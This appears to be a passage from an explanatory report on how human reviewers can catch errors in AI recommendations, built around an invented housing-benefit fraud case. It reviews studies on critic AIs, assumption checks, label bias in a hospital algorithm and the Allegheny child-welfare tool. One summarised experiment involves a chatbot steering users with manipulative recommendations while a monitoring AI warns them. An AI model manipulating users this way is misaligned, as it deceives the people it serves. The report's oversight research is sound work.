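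Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. People opened much more evidence than in the experiment with links, probably partly because it was more convenient. The comparison is loose, because the tasks differed in other ways and a five-minute limit for each claim kept participants focused. It still supports putting the bank statement beside the total instead of behind a link to another system. But having the evidence open does not guarantee that a person judges it well. Some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable, although the researchers had removed the sources' names.

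Medical training does not seem to remove the risk. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and lay people assessed images with AI recommendations. Adding explanations did more harm than good in some situations. In the MIT Solve experiment, too, domain experts were no less susceptible to rationales than other screeners.

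### Critiques written by a second AI

An office could have another AI examine each recommendation and write down its objections. That AI could read every page of every file, which no caseworker has time to do. The earlier trial in which physicians saw accuracy ratings from other language models suggests that a second AI's assessment can help. But those physicians also saw the first model's benchmark results, which may account for some of the gain, and a rating is much cruder than a written critique.

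False alarms limit the benefit of a critic, as they did for the self-checking models in the first section. Suppose a critic examines 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. It objects to 70 of the wrong ones and to 10% of the 900 right ones, so 90 of its 160 objections are mistaken. A reviewer who upholds every objection corrects 70 errors and introduces 90, leaving 120 errors where there were 100. If the reviewer instead checks each objection and upholds 60 of the justified ones and 10 of the mistaken ones, 50 errors remain, including the 30 that the critic missed.

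A critic that raises no objection may also mislead reviewers. Irons and colleagues told participants who saw the AI explanations that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. They had actually instructed the model to justify the answer, although it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. These participants caught only about 41% of the wrong answers. They also rated their trust in the AI that had extracted the answers at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups. This isn't a fair test of critics in general, because a model told to look for faults would behave differently, but it does suggest that people take a second AI's approval as a reason to stop checking.

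People may also defer to objections. In the chatbot experiment described in the previous section, warnings from a separate AI that monitored the conversation made participants follow fewer steered recommendations. Yet Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that 80% of participants across all conditions flagged none of the manipulative messages. Participants who heeded the warnings may have done so without working out what was wrong, or may have noticed the problem and not bothered to flag it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite an experiment in which mistaken monitors led people away from accurate content.

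A critic could ask questions instead of delivering verdicts, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested several kinds of support for planning meals for people with diabetes. AI-generated questions did not significantly improve accuracy, but only 18 people received them, too few to rule out a useful effect. Poonsiriwong and colleagues mention another study in which presenting an assessment as a question improved people's judgement more than a causal explanation did.

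A critique is probably most useful when the reviewer can check it quickly. A caseworker can check "The deposits on the bank statement add up to £1,950" by adding up a few figures on one page, but would have to go through the whole file to check "This recommendation appears unreliable". An office should also avoid showing a green tick when the critic finds nothing, because reviewers might then skip checks they would otherwise have made.

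### When every statement is true

Suppose the caseworker checks all five statements and finds nothing false, but the £750 that arrived on 12 March was a loan from the claimant's sister. The family's income was £1,400, well below the limit, so the office should not suspend the payment. The rationale did not include the claim that the £750 was income, so checking its statements could not expose the mistake.

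Checking the same documents more carefully may not reveal the loan. In a study of six food-science researchers, Lee and colleagues found that users could not verify information missing from both the retrieved material and their own knowledge. If the bank statement shows only the sister's surname and an amount, the caseworker will learn about the loan only by asking the family where the money came from.

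## How can a reviewer find the unstated assumptions?

Every figure in the housing-benefit recommendation was correct, but the system treated a loan as income. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin used the term "warrant" for whatever justifies a step from evidence to conclusion, and observed that people usually leave it unstated. To find it, a reviewer has to examine how the recommendation gets from its evidence to its conclusion.

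A reviewer can find unstated assumptions by asking, for each step from evidence to recommendation, what would have to be true for the step to follow. The reviewer then asks how likely each assumption is to be true, and what would change if it were false.

The reviewer has to word an unstated assumption specifically. Suppose a recommendation treats the £2,150 deposited in a family's account in March as the family's income. "If the account received £2,150, the family's income was £2,150" fills the gap in the reasoning but only repeats the step. "Every deposit in March was income" is more useful because it brings exceptions to mind, such as loans, refunds and transfers from savings. The reviewer can test the assumption by supposing that it is false. If the step still works, the recommendation did not depend on that assumption.

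### Four steps in the housing-benefit case

| Step | What would have to be true | How likely it is | What changes if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account received £2,150, so the family's income was £2,150 | Every deposit was income | Open to doubt, because of an irregular deposit of £750 | Income may be £1,400, which is under the limit |
| Income was £2,150, so the family was over the limit for March | The money counts towards the month in which it arrived | Likely for ordinary wages, less so for back pay | The family may have been under the limit in March |
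| The family declared £1,400, so it hid £750 | The family knew about the £750 when it signed the declaration | Unknown until the caseworker compares the dates | The family may owe money without having hidden any |
| The family was over the limit in March, so the office should suspend the payment now | The family is still over the limit | Unknown, because the evidence covers one month | The office may have to recover money for March but keep paying |

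The list of assumptions could go on indefinitely, to include even that the bank's computers add correctly. The caseworker can limit it to assumptions that could realistically be false and would change the decision if they were. The assumption in the first row meets both conditions, and a letter to the family might settle whether it is true. The next section covers assumptions about what counts as a household or as fraud, which are harder to see.

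The "how likely" column is the weakest part of the method if the caseworker has to guess. An office can improve on guesses by recording what families say when asked about irregular deposits. If 10 of the last 100 such deposits turned out to be loans or refunds, the next caseworker can start with an estimate of 10%.

An unproven assumption is not enough reason to override a recommendation. Suppose 400 of the office's 1,000 recommendations depend on an irregular deposit being income, and in 40 of those cases the deposit was not income. A caseworker who overrides all 400 corrects 40 errors and introduces 360. If the caseworker instead asks every family and believes every explanation, and a tenth of the other 360 families give a false one, the caseworker corrects 40 errors and introduces 36. Requiring documents would prevent many of those 36 errors, but it would also leave some of the 40 uncorrected,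 because a loan between sisters may leave no paperwork.

### How intelligence analysts do it

Intelligence analysts use an established form of this method, the Key Assumptions Check. *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a US government manual of analytic techniques, tells analysts to write down their current conclusion and list every premise it rests on, stated or unstated. They then ask why each premise must be true and whether it would hold under all conditions. They keep only the premises the conclusion cannot do without, and consider what information would undermine them. *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2010), by Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, has analysts sort the premises into solid, valid with caveats, and unsupported.

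The manual's example is the search for a sniper in the Washington area in October 2002. Investigators assumed he was a white man acting alone and driving a white van. Police eventually arrested two Black men who had been using a blue car. Listing the assumptions might have kept other suspects and vehicles in view. However, the manual was written after the case was solved, so the example illustrates the technique but doesn't test it.

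Agencies widely teach the Key Assumptions Check, but it has had very little testing. In a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Artner, Girven and Bruce found that US intelligence agencies had made little systematic effort to evaluate structured techniques of this kind. No controlled trial appears to have tested whether the Key Assumptions Check by itself makes analysts' conclusions more accurate.

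Checking for unstated assumptions may not improve a reviewer's judgement. Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue that such techniques target one error, usually overconfidence, and ignore the risk of causing the opposite one. A caseworker who used the check could catch more of the wrong recommendations but also override more of the correct ones. They also argue that extra steps can make judgements less consistent, because two analysts may list different assumptions from the same evidence and weigh them differently.

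Analysts also usually do the check as a team and may spend hours on a question, whereas a caseworker may have ten minutes. An office could have a team list the assumptions once for each type of recommendation, such as those based on bank deposits. The caseworker would then only have to decide which are doubtful in the family's case.

### An experiment with 214 people

The most direct test with AI output is an online experiment from July and August 2025. Researchers gave 214 people in Britain and the United States five writing tasks each. For each task, the language model GPT-4o had already produced a plan of four to six steps and a draft that followed it. Participants had to judge whether the plan and draft were ready to use and write feedback on them.

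Three of the five plans contained an error, which the draft repeated. A plan for a report on customers' reviews of an app included emphasising the praise, although many customers had complained. A plan for summarising a city council meeting left out the follow-up actions the mayor needed to know about. A plan for a news summary added steps on Anne Frank's resilience and the importance of her diary, although the readers, managers of the Anne Frank House, needed the new findings about when she died.

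After a first look, participants did one of four things.

| Group | People | Task before the final assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | Choose at least one step of the plan and identify what the AI had assumed |
| What-if | 50 | Choose the most critical step and write what would happen if it failed or changed |
| Both | 59 | Answer the assumptions prompt, then the what-if prompt |
| Neither | 60 | Click a button to proceed |

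The two prompts are forms of cognitive forcing, but they come after the recommendation and concern how the AI approached the task. The researchers scored people's written feedback against the planted errors. Feedback was accurate if it identified the error or correctly found none. They counted a person as overreliant if the feedback accepted the plan or draft when the task contained an error, and as underreliant if it rejected the plan or draft when the task was sound.

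The assumptions group had the lowest overreliance and the what-if group the highest, a statistically significant difference (χ² = 10.25, p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). No other difference in overreliance was significant, including the one between the assumptions group and the group with no prompt. The paper concludes that the assumptions prompt most effectively reduced overreliance, but the significant difference cannot show that this prompt is better than no prompt, because it could also have arisen if the what-if question increased overreliance.

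The assumptions group also had the lowest underreliance, and the group with no prompt had the highest, but none of these differences was significant. There was no sign that thinking about assumptions made people reject sound drafts.

Even the significant result is weaker than it looks. The published effect size matches a test that treats 285 judgements as independent, although each of the 95 people in the two groups made three. Someone who misses one error is probably more likely to miss the next, so these judgements provide less evidence than 285 from different people would.

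Another problem is that the groups ended up different sizes. The researchers assigned people to the four conditions in rotation, so the groups should have started out about equal, and they attribute the differences to people dropping out. If each group began with at least 60 people, a quarter or more of the assumptions group left. Those who stayed may have been more diligent than those who left, which would make the prompt look more effective than it was.

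### A contradiction in the appendix

The researchers analysed the accuracy of the feedback using a mixed-effects model to allow for several answers coming from the same person. They adjusted for the task and for people's thinking styles and experience with AI. The model's results, as published, contradict the paper's main conclusion. The odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half as high in the assumptions group as in the group with no prompt (odds ratio 0.45, 95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.75). The adjusted accuracy rates were 33% for assumptions, 42% for both prompts, 52% for no prompt and 58% for what-if.

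This order reverses the one in the unadjusted results, where the assumptions group was the most accurate and the what-if group the least. The paper still describes the two sets of results as consistent.

Someone most likely swapped the codes for right and wrong answers when fitting the model. The unadjusted results show lower accuracy on the three faulty tasks, but the model shows higher accuracy on them, so the difference between tasks is reversed as well as the difference between groups. One sentence in the appendix also interprets the result as fewer mistakes in the assumptions group. If the codes were swapped, 33% is the share of wrong answers, and the prompt more than halved the odds of a mistake compared with no prompt. That would support the prompt more strongly than anything in the main results.

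But the appendix defines the outcome as a correct answer and reports as a key finding that the assumptions group was the least accurate. It also gives two incompatible p-values for the comparison with the no-prompt group, 0.002 and, after correction, 0.33. Correcting for all six comparisons among the four groups would raise 0.002 to at most 0.012, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong.

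Unless the researchers correct the appendix or release their data, the experiment supports only the narrow conclusion that, in a simple comparison, people who considered assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who considered what would happen if a step failed. The experiment does not establish whether the first group did better than people who received no prompt, and the model that might have shown this is unusable as it stands.

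### What the assumptions prompt gave people

Participants had help finding the assumptions. For each step, GPT-4o had written two statements, one meant as a real assumption and the other as a distractor, and participants could select either or add their own. Some statements nearly gave away the planted error. For the faulty step in the app report, one option was that highlighting positives keeps up the team's confidence "and that is most important". The error in the last step of the council summary was that it left out the action items, and one option was that action items are not what executives need to focus on.

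An office cannot count on getting hints this good. A system that has wrongly counted a loan as income may produce a list of sensible assumptions about dates and limits that leaves out the assumption that every deposit is income.

The prompt may also have worked by sending people back to the documents. In separate interviews, the researchers watched 12 people do some of the tasks. Five relied mainly on the draft at first, and three looked at the plan only when they needed it. Both prompts led people to inspect steps they had skipped, and many also reopened the source material. One participant, who had skimmed the app report without knowing where to begin, went back to a step in the plan and noticed that the AI seemed to assume access to information that was not in the reviews. If rereading the source is what helps, a simpler instruction to reread it might work as well, but the experiment did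 not include one.

According to the paper's abstract, participants found the what-if prompt the most helpful. The detailed results are less clear. Participants rated the two prompts together as significantly more helpful than either one alone, and the ratings of the single prompts did not differ significantly. In the interviews, six people liked the assumptions prompt best and four liked the what-if prompt best, which some found tiring or disruptive. Despite the high ratings, the group that received both prompts showed no significant reduction in overreliance.

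The prompts did not significantly change how demanding people found the tasks overall, but participants did only five tasks in an hour, while a caseworker would see the prompts all year. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that people pay less attention to security warnings as these repeat, although varying a warning's appearance slows the decline. Caseworkers who are asked the same question about assumptions hundreds of times may likewise start giving a stock answer.

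### Imagining that the decision has failed

A premortem also asks people to think about failure, but it has them assume that the failure has already happened. Gary Klein, the psychologist who developed it, described the procedure in *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. A team leader announces that the plan has failed badly. Everyone privately writes down reasons for the failure, the team reads them out in turn, and the leader uses them to strengthen the plan. A caseworker could do a short version alone by imagining that a tribunal has just overturned the suspension and explaining why. "The money was a loan" might come to mind more easily that way than if the caseworker simply asked what the recommendation assumes.

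The what-if prompt is not a fair test of this idea, because people had to imagine that a step had failed and describe the consequences. In a premortem, people start with the consequence and look for its causes, and an unstated assumption would appear among those causes.

Mitchell, Russo and Pennington's 1989 experiments examined how many explanations people gave for an event and what kinds, not whether the explanations were correct. Klein nevertheless cited the research as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it. The experiments also found that being certain of the outcome mattered more than whether it was in the past or the future.

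In a 2010 experiment, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had people evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticising it did. Lower confidence is useful when people are overconfident, but it does not show that they found the plan's real flaws.

A premortem could also make a caseworker too ready to override. In experiments that Lee Ross and colleagues published in 1977, people who explained how a hypothetical event might have happened then judged it more likely, even though they knew it was hypothetical. Similarly, a caseworker who invents a good story about a loan may start to believe the loan is real. The story is a good enough reason to write to the family, but not to continue the payment without asking.

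### Assumptions that a reviewer can edit

Some systems could show their assumptions and let the reviewer change them. Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, began by watching 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT. Of the 301 requests the participants typed, 36 corrected a wrong assumption by the AI. One person, for example, wanted to place each row of data in several classes, but the AI had put each row in only the closest one. Participants could make such corrections only after the AI had produced a result, and only if they noticed the problem.

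The researchers then built two tools that display the assumptions. One goes through the analysis step by step, showing each step's assumptions with its code. The other first lists the assumptions for the whole task, grouped by the data columns they concern, then shows a plan and finally the code. Users can edit any of these.

A tool like this would suit the housing-benefit case. It might show the line "count every deposit as income", which the caseworker could change to leave out the deposit of 12 March. The total would drop from £2,150 to £1,400 and the recommendation to suspend would disappear. The caseworker would see that the recommendation depends on that deposit without working out the consequences by hand, but would still need to find out from another source whether the deposit was a loan.

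Eighteen people tried both new tools and an ordinary chat version. They felt significantly more in control with the new tools and found it easier to check and correct the AI, but they did not complete more tasks successfully or finish faster. The improvement in verification mentioned in the previous section was therefore in participants' ratings. With only 18 participants, the experiment could have missed a real gain in task success or speed.

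In a later study, from 2025, Kazemitabaar and others had people learning to program work through the reasoning behind a solution before they saw the AI's code. Of the techniques they compared, this one kept learners most engaged. That supports making people work on the intermediate steps, though learning to program is a different aim from catching a wrong suspension.

### Reminding reviewers what the system cannot observe

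An office could give caseworkers a standing list of things the system has no record of, such as why somebody sent money, what a family received in cash and who has moved out since the last declaration. Each item points to a possible assumption, because a recommendation made without a relevant fact has to rest on an assumption about it.

Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues tested prompts of this kind in an online experiment (*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, 2022). They told participants about potentially relevant information that a model did not have. The prompts could change how participants combined this information with the model's output, but did not necessarily improve their predictions.

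One possible reason is that knowing a fact is missing does not tell a reviewer how much it matters. A caseworker who learns that the system has no data on the purpose of a deposit still doesn't know whether to discount one recommendation in ten or one in two. The Allegheny hotline workers could judge this better because they had the missing information. A reminder is probably most useful when the reviewer can get the missing information by making a phone call or opening another file.

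### Who should write the list?

The system can list its assumptions for every case in seconds, and the list may include technical ones that no caseworker would guess, such as how it treats a month with missing data. But the list has the same weakness as a written rationale, because whatever led the system to treat the deposit as income may also keep that assumption off the list. A long list that omits one assumption could make the caseworker more confident than having no list would.

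Caseworkers know facts about families that the system doesn't include, such as that relatives lend each other money before the rent is due. They may know little about how the system calculates income, and new staff may know little about either the families or the calculation. A tired caseworker who is given an empty box to fill in can write "the data are correct" every time.

No published study appears to compare reviewers who start with a blank page to reviewers who start with the system's list of assumptions. In the 2025 experiment, everyone who received the assumptions prompt saw the AI's suggestions, and in the data-analysis experiment the AI always wrote the first version, so neither had a group that started with a blank page. A useful trial would test both approaches, plus a third in which reviewers write their own list before seeing the system's. It would have to include sound recommendations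 as well as wrong ones, because a longer list gives reviewers more reasons to override both.

Having the caseworker start with a blank page and then read the system's list seems the best arrangement to try first. It keeps the caseworker from considering only what the system suggests, and the system can still add what the caseworker does not know. It also takes the most time, so an office might use it only for decisions that could make a family lose its home.

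Reviewers can also learn which assumptions fail from families who won their appeals and from welfare advisers, who hear explanations that never reach a caseworker. An office that reads a year of successful appeals before writing its standing list would probably include loans between relatives, even if neither the system nor any caseworker had thought of them.

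## How can a reviewer question the categories the system uses?

A caseworker can ask a family whether a deposit was a loan, but will find it much harder to notice that the office defines fraud oddly, because the same definition applies to every file and no document in the files contradicts it. Deciding what counts as fraud is a categorisation choice, and somebody usually made it long before the caseworker opened the case.

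Suppose the benefits office in the invented case first uses a model trained on the office's past cases to give each family a fraud score from 0 to 100. It then compares a family's bank records with its declaration only if the family scores 70 or more. The family in the case scored 74.

### Five choices behind one recommendation

| Choice | In the housing-benefit case | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
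| Population: whose cases the developers used | Mostly families that investigators had picked out | The model may fit other families badly |
| Label: the recorded result that the model predicts | "Fraud", as past investigators entered it | Some of those families had only misread a form |
| Proxy: the quantity that stands in for what matters | Deposits stand for income, and registration at the address stands for living there | A loan counts as income, and the son who moved out in February still counts as part of the household |
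| Threshold: the score at which a case becomes "high risk" | 70 | A family that scores 69 may be no different |
| Options on the reviewer's screen | "Suspend" and "continue" | The caseworker can't choose to write to the family first |

A database entry can be both a label and a proxy. When an investigator types "fraud", that entry becomes the label and also stands in for whether the family meant to hide money, which nobody observed.

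The caseworker can correct some of these choices for one family, for example by finding out where the son lives. The population and the label are harder to question because their effects show up only across many families, so checking one flagged family's bank statement won't reveal them. Suppose 10,000 families have irregular wages, 10,000 have regular wages, and 5% of each group hide income. Investigators check a random 20% of the first group and a random 5% of the second, and catch every family they check that is hiding income. They record 100 cases of fraud in the first group and 25 in the second. If the developers treat every uninvestigated family as honest, the model will rate families with irregular wages as four times as risky as those with regular wages, although both groups hide income at the same rate.

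The Allegheny hotline tool is a real example of how past decisions can affect a model. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes its second version, which the county introduced in December 2018. The developers had 82,211 records of children named in calls, but built the model from only the 45,801 in which the county had investigated. Hotline workers then used the scores to decide whether to investigate at all.

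*Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), from Allegheny County's Department of Human Services, reports that in the data for the first version of the risk model, the county had removed 13% of the investigated children from their homes within two years, compared with 5% of the others. Workers may have picked out the children in most danger, but an investigation also gives the county an opportunity to find grounds for removal, and these percentages can't separate the two explanations.

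### A health score that predicted cost

American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used insurance claims data, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital treated that prediction as a measure of how much help the patient needed.

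| At the same risk score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Cost in the following year, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

The system predicted cost about equally accurately for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to get, even for insured people, and that discrimination and distrust of doctors also contribute to the difference in cost.

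The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above that line with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the simulated group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers also trained new models on the same kind of data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then confirmed the original finding on data from 3.7 million patients. In that data, a label that combined health with cost reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

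A doctor reviewing a single patient could not have caught the fault by checking the prediction, because if the score implied a cost of about $35,000, the bills would probably come to roughly that. The researchers found it only when they compared thousands of scores with a second measure, the patients' health. That measure has weaknesses too, because people who seldom see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. The researchers therefore also compared test results such as blood pressure and blood sugar, and again found Black patients in worse health at the same score.

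Doctors had some chance to make up for the label. The hospital gave them information about patients whose scores were above the 55th percentile and asked them to consider enrolling those patients. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health among them would have given 26.9%. By that comparison, the doctors' choices achieved about a tenth of the increase that a better label could have produced. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so the doctors may not be responsible for the whole shortfall.

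The label also affects how an organisation counts its reviewers' mistakes. Suppose a doctor enrols a sick patient with a low score, and the patient's bills stay low. A hospital that judges the decision by cost would conclude that the doctor overrode a correct recommendation, which raises the false override rate, while one that judges it by illness would conclude that the doctor caught an error. A hospital that calculated both rates from cost data could inadvertently train its doctors to stop making helpful overrides.

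### What the hotline workers noticed

Reviewers can sometimes see that a system is predicting the wrong thing for their purpose. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors who used the Allegheny tool. The workers had to judge whether a child was safe now, but the tool predicted events over the next two years. One worker also saw that investigating a family could itself raise the risk the tool was predicting, because only the county could remove a child.

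Most workers said that the score played a minor part in their decisions. They looked at what the caller had alleged and overrode high scores when they saw no immediate danger. One supervisor gave the example of a teenager who was skipping school and got a high score because of the family's records with other services, although truancy did not put a 15- or 16-year-old at high risk. Workers also discounted scores that seemed to come from parents repeatedly reporting each other during a custody dispute. One screener set aside a parent's criminal history because the parent's record had been clean for a decade.

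All four supervisors and four of the screeners said the score, a two-year forecast, helped when they were unsure or, in one case, short of time. But workers did not know how they were supposed to combine it with a judgement about immediate safety. Some also followed high scores against their own judgement because they felt pressure from management (covered in a later section).

The designers deliberately chose a two-year outcome to make workers think beyond the immediate allegation. A worker who ignores long-term danger may leave a child in a harmful home. Kawakami and colleagues did not measure what happened to the children, so their interviews cannot show whether workers made better decisions when they overrode the tool because they saw no immediate danger. The interviews do show that the tool predicted a long-term outcome while workers assessed immediate danger, so it is misleading to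 call either one more accurate without specifying what is being judged.

Workers did not always describe their own behaviour accurately. One screener said the score had never changed a recommendation, then changed one from no investigation to investigation after seeing a high score that was still below the level that made investigation mandatory. Allegheny County DHS's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* also reports that screeners' decisions followed predicted removal risk more closely after the county introduced the tool. It cites an estimate that the tool reduced the gap in removal rates between Black and White children after investigation from 4.3% to 1.2%. A tool with a questionable label may still do some good, although a smaller gap doesn't show that the county removed the right children.

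Workers also misunderstood parts of the model. They thought that reports with more people scored higher. More parents or alleged perpetrators did raise the score, but more children lowered it. Some believed that the allegation had little effect, although the developers had added broad categories of allegation in 2018. The county had told workers little about the model so that they could not manipulate its inputs. Workers tried to learn how it worked by guessing scores in advance, or by leaving out a family member and running the tool again. An office has to tell reviewers what its categories are if it wants them to question those categories.

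### Questions from research on measurement

Social scientists often study things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or poverty, and have developed tests of validity, meaning whether a measure captures what it is supposed to. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply these tests to computer systems and divide validity into seven parts. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) summarises several of these parts as questions, including whether the measure looks plausible, whether it agrees with other measures of the same thing and what else it captures. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses the framework to examine language models that grade text.

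A caseworker cannot run a validation study between two files, but could ask four questions based on this research:

- What did the system measure, and what is the office using it to stand for?
- Who assigned the label, and what did they know when they did so?
- Which cases never got a label?
- What lies just across the threshold?

A reviewer who asks what a score measures needs an answer that names the recorded event. Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. The methodology for the tool's second version describes it as a prediction of whether a court will order the child's removal from home. Unless the county has changed the target since, a worker who relied on the web page would misunderstand the score. Harm and removal are different outcomes, because a child can suffer harm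 that no one discovers, and a removal depends on what officials decide as well as on what happens at home.

The developers knew that the tool might be predicting the county's own behaviour, so they compared its scores with hospital records. Children classed as high-risk had 1.73 times the odds of a later hospital visit for injury. The developers also checked cancer, which the score should not predict, and reported no strong relationship. This supports their view that the score reflects danger to children. But among non-Black children, the odds ratio was 1.68 for cancer (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43) and 1.60 for abusive injury. Chance could explain why the cancer figure is higher, but that figure still raises the possibility that the score partly reflects poor health or frequent use of hospitals.

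In the housing-benefit case, the caseworker could ask who marked past files as "fraud" and read ten of them. If three contain an honest mistake on a confusing form, the score partly predicts who finds the form confusing. Ten files are too few to estimate how often honest mistakes are marked as fraud, but enough to justify checking a larger sample.

The caseworker could ask which families were never investigated and how investigators chose the ones they looked into. If they relied on tip-offs, the model may predict which families have hostile neighbours. The office can find out more by investigating a random sample of families, much as the Dutch authority suggests.

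The caseworker could compare a few families that scored 68 or 69, just below the threshold, with a few that scored 70 or 71. If the files look alike, the caseworker should give the "high risk" label little weight for families near the threshold. It also helps to know why the office chose 70. If it did so because its staff could handle 1,000 cases a year, then hiring more staff would make more families "high risk" without any change in their behaviour.

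Allegheny's second version makes this comparison harder. According to Vaithianathan and colleagues, a referral counted as high-risk if its score was above 17 out of 20 and it included a child aged 16 or younger. The screen then showed "High-Risk Protocol" instead of the number, so a worker could not distinguish an 18 from a 20. The developers set the scores so that each covered 5% of children's records, which puts 15% of records above 17. But 24% of referrals met the high-risk definition, probably because each referral took the highest score of any child in it, which gives a family with several children more chances to score above 17.

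None of the experiments described so far asked reviewers these four questions and measured whether they made better decisions, so an office should not assume that the questions will raise the detection rate. A caseworker who learns that "fraud" includes honest mistakes still doesn't know whether this family made one, and Holstein and colleagues' reminders about missing information have a similar limit. The questions are better suited to finding faults that someone else can investigate.

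### Getting a fault from the case file to the developers

A caseworker who learns that the son has moved out can correct the recommendation for his family, but the system will still count the next family's son after he moves out. The caseworker may never realise the problem is common. If 40 of 1,000 recommendations wrongly treat a loan or refund as income, and 20 caseworkers share the files equally, each will see about two, and only someone who collects their reports will see all 40.

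Caseworkers also should not each fix the category on their own. If one stops counting irregular deposits and another continues, two families in the same position will get different decisions. Changing a label can also make a system worse at something else. In the hospital study, the patients ranked highest by predicted chronic conditions accounted for 14.8% of all chronic conditions and 12.1% of total costs. Those ranked highest by predicted cost accounted for 10.5% of the conditions and 16.5% of the costs. Somebody responsible for the whole programme has to decide whether identifying illness or predicting cost matters more.

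Caseworkers need a way to report a category that doesn't fit, separately from their decision on the case. They may accept a recommendation but still have a problem to report, for example when a family was over the limit but the system labelled an honest mistake as fraud. Someone with access to all the files should group the reports, check how often each problem occurs and take it to the people who can change the label or threshold. That person should also tell the caseworkers what happened to their reports.

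Allegheny County redesigned its tool partly because of workers' experience. The first version contained two models. One predicted whether a child would be removed from home. The other, the re-referral model, predicted whether someone would report the child again after the county had decided not to investigate. Workers saw whichever score was higher. The second version dropped the re-referral model. Vaithianathan and colleagues explain that its high scores could reflect custody disputes and other situations that produce repeated calls about the same issue, and that staff were less likely to see those calls as suitable for investigation. The developers also dropped it because Black children were overrepresented in referrals and because hospital data suggested that the re-referral score added nothing useful to the removal score.

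The published methodology does not explain how workers' views reached the developers or how much influence they had. Workers' influence on another change is clearer. Kawakami and colleagues report that the developers added the allegation categories in 2018 because workers wanted the score to reflect what callers had alleged.

But workers did not find the routine way of reporting problems useful. Supervisors who overrode a high-risk recommendation had to write an explanation, which was also meant as feedback for the developers. Some never learned whether anyone had read it, and others received replies explaining why the score was right. One worker told the researchers, "The input does not feel like a two-way street," and some workers had stopped giving feedback.

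Even a good reporting route would miss some faults, because reviewers can report only what they see. A caseworker who reads only files that score 70 or more will never see the file of a family that the model wrongly scored at 20. An office therefore also needs to compare scores across many families, as the hospital researchers did across patients, using a measure that does not come from the same label as the scores.

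Repairs also take time. Allegheny used the re-referral model for more than two years before replacing it. Until a benefits office can fix a faulty category, it could tell caseworkers which recommendations are affected and how to handle them, such as by asking about every irregular deposit before suspending a payment.

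## Does it help to consider the alternatives the system rejected?

When a system recommends one decision, the reviewer tends to check whether that decision is acceptable and may never compare it with another. In the housing-benefit case, the system's rationale is that the family's irregular deposits are consistent with undeclared work. The caseworker opens the bank statement, finds irregular deposits and agrees. The deposits are just as consistent with a loan from a sister, but the caseworker can finish this check without thinking of that.

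To decide whether the £750 was wages or a loan, the caseworker has to ask how much more likely the evidence would be under one explanation than under the other. The deposit would appear on the statement either way, so the caseworker can't tell from it alone which it was. The system may also have passed over another decision, such as writing to the family before suspending anything.

An office could ask the reviewer to argue for a different option, have the system show evidence for and against several options, or have another person or program present the opposing case.

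### Arguing for the opposite

In *Considering the opposite*, psychologists Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed that several biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They ran two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and the other on how people test their impression of someone's personality. They told some participants to consider the opposite and gave others materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

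The instruction gives people something specific to do. According to the summary in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), people imagined how they would have responded if the same evidence had pointed the other way. A caseworker could ask whether one month's bank statement would be enough to clear the family if it showed no irregular deposits. If not, one month's statement may also be too little to justify suspending the payment.

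The same approach reduces anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found in *Overcoming the inevitable anchoring effect* that a suggested value influenced experts' estimates less when they listed arguments against it.

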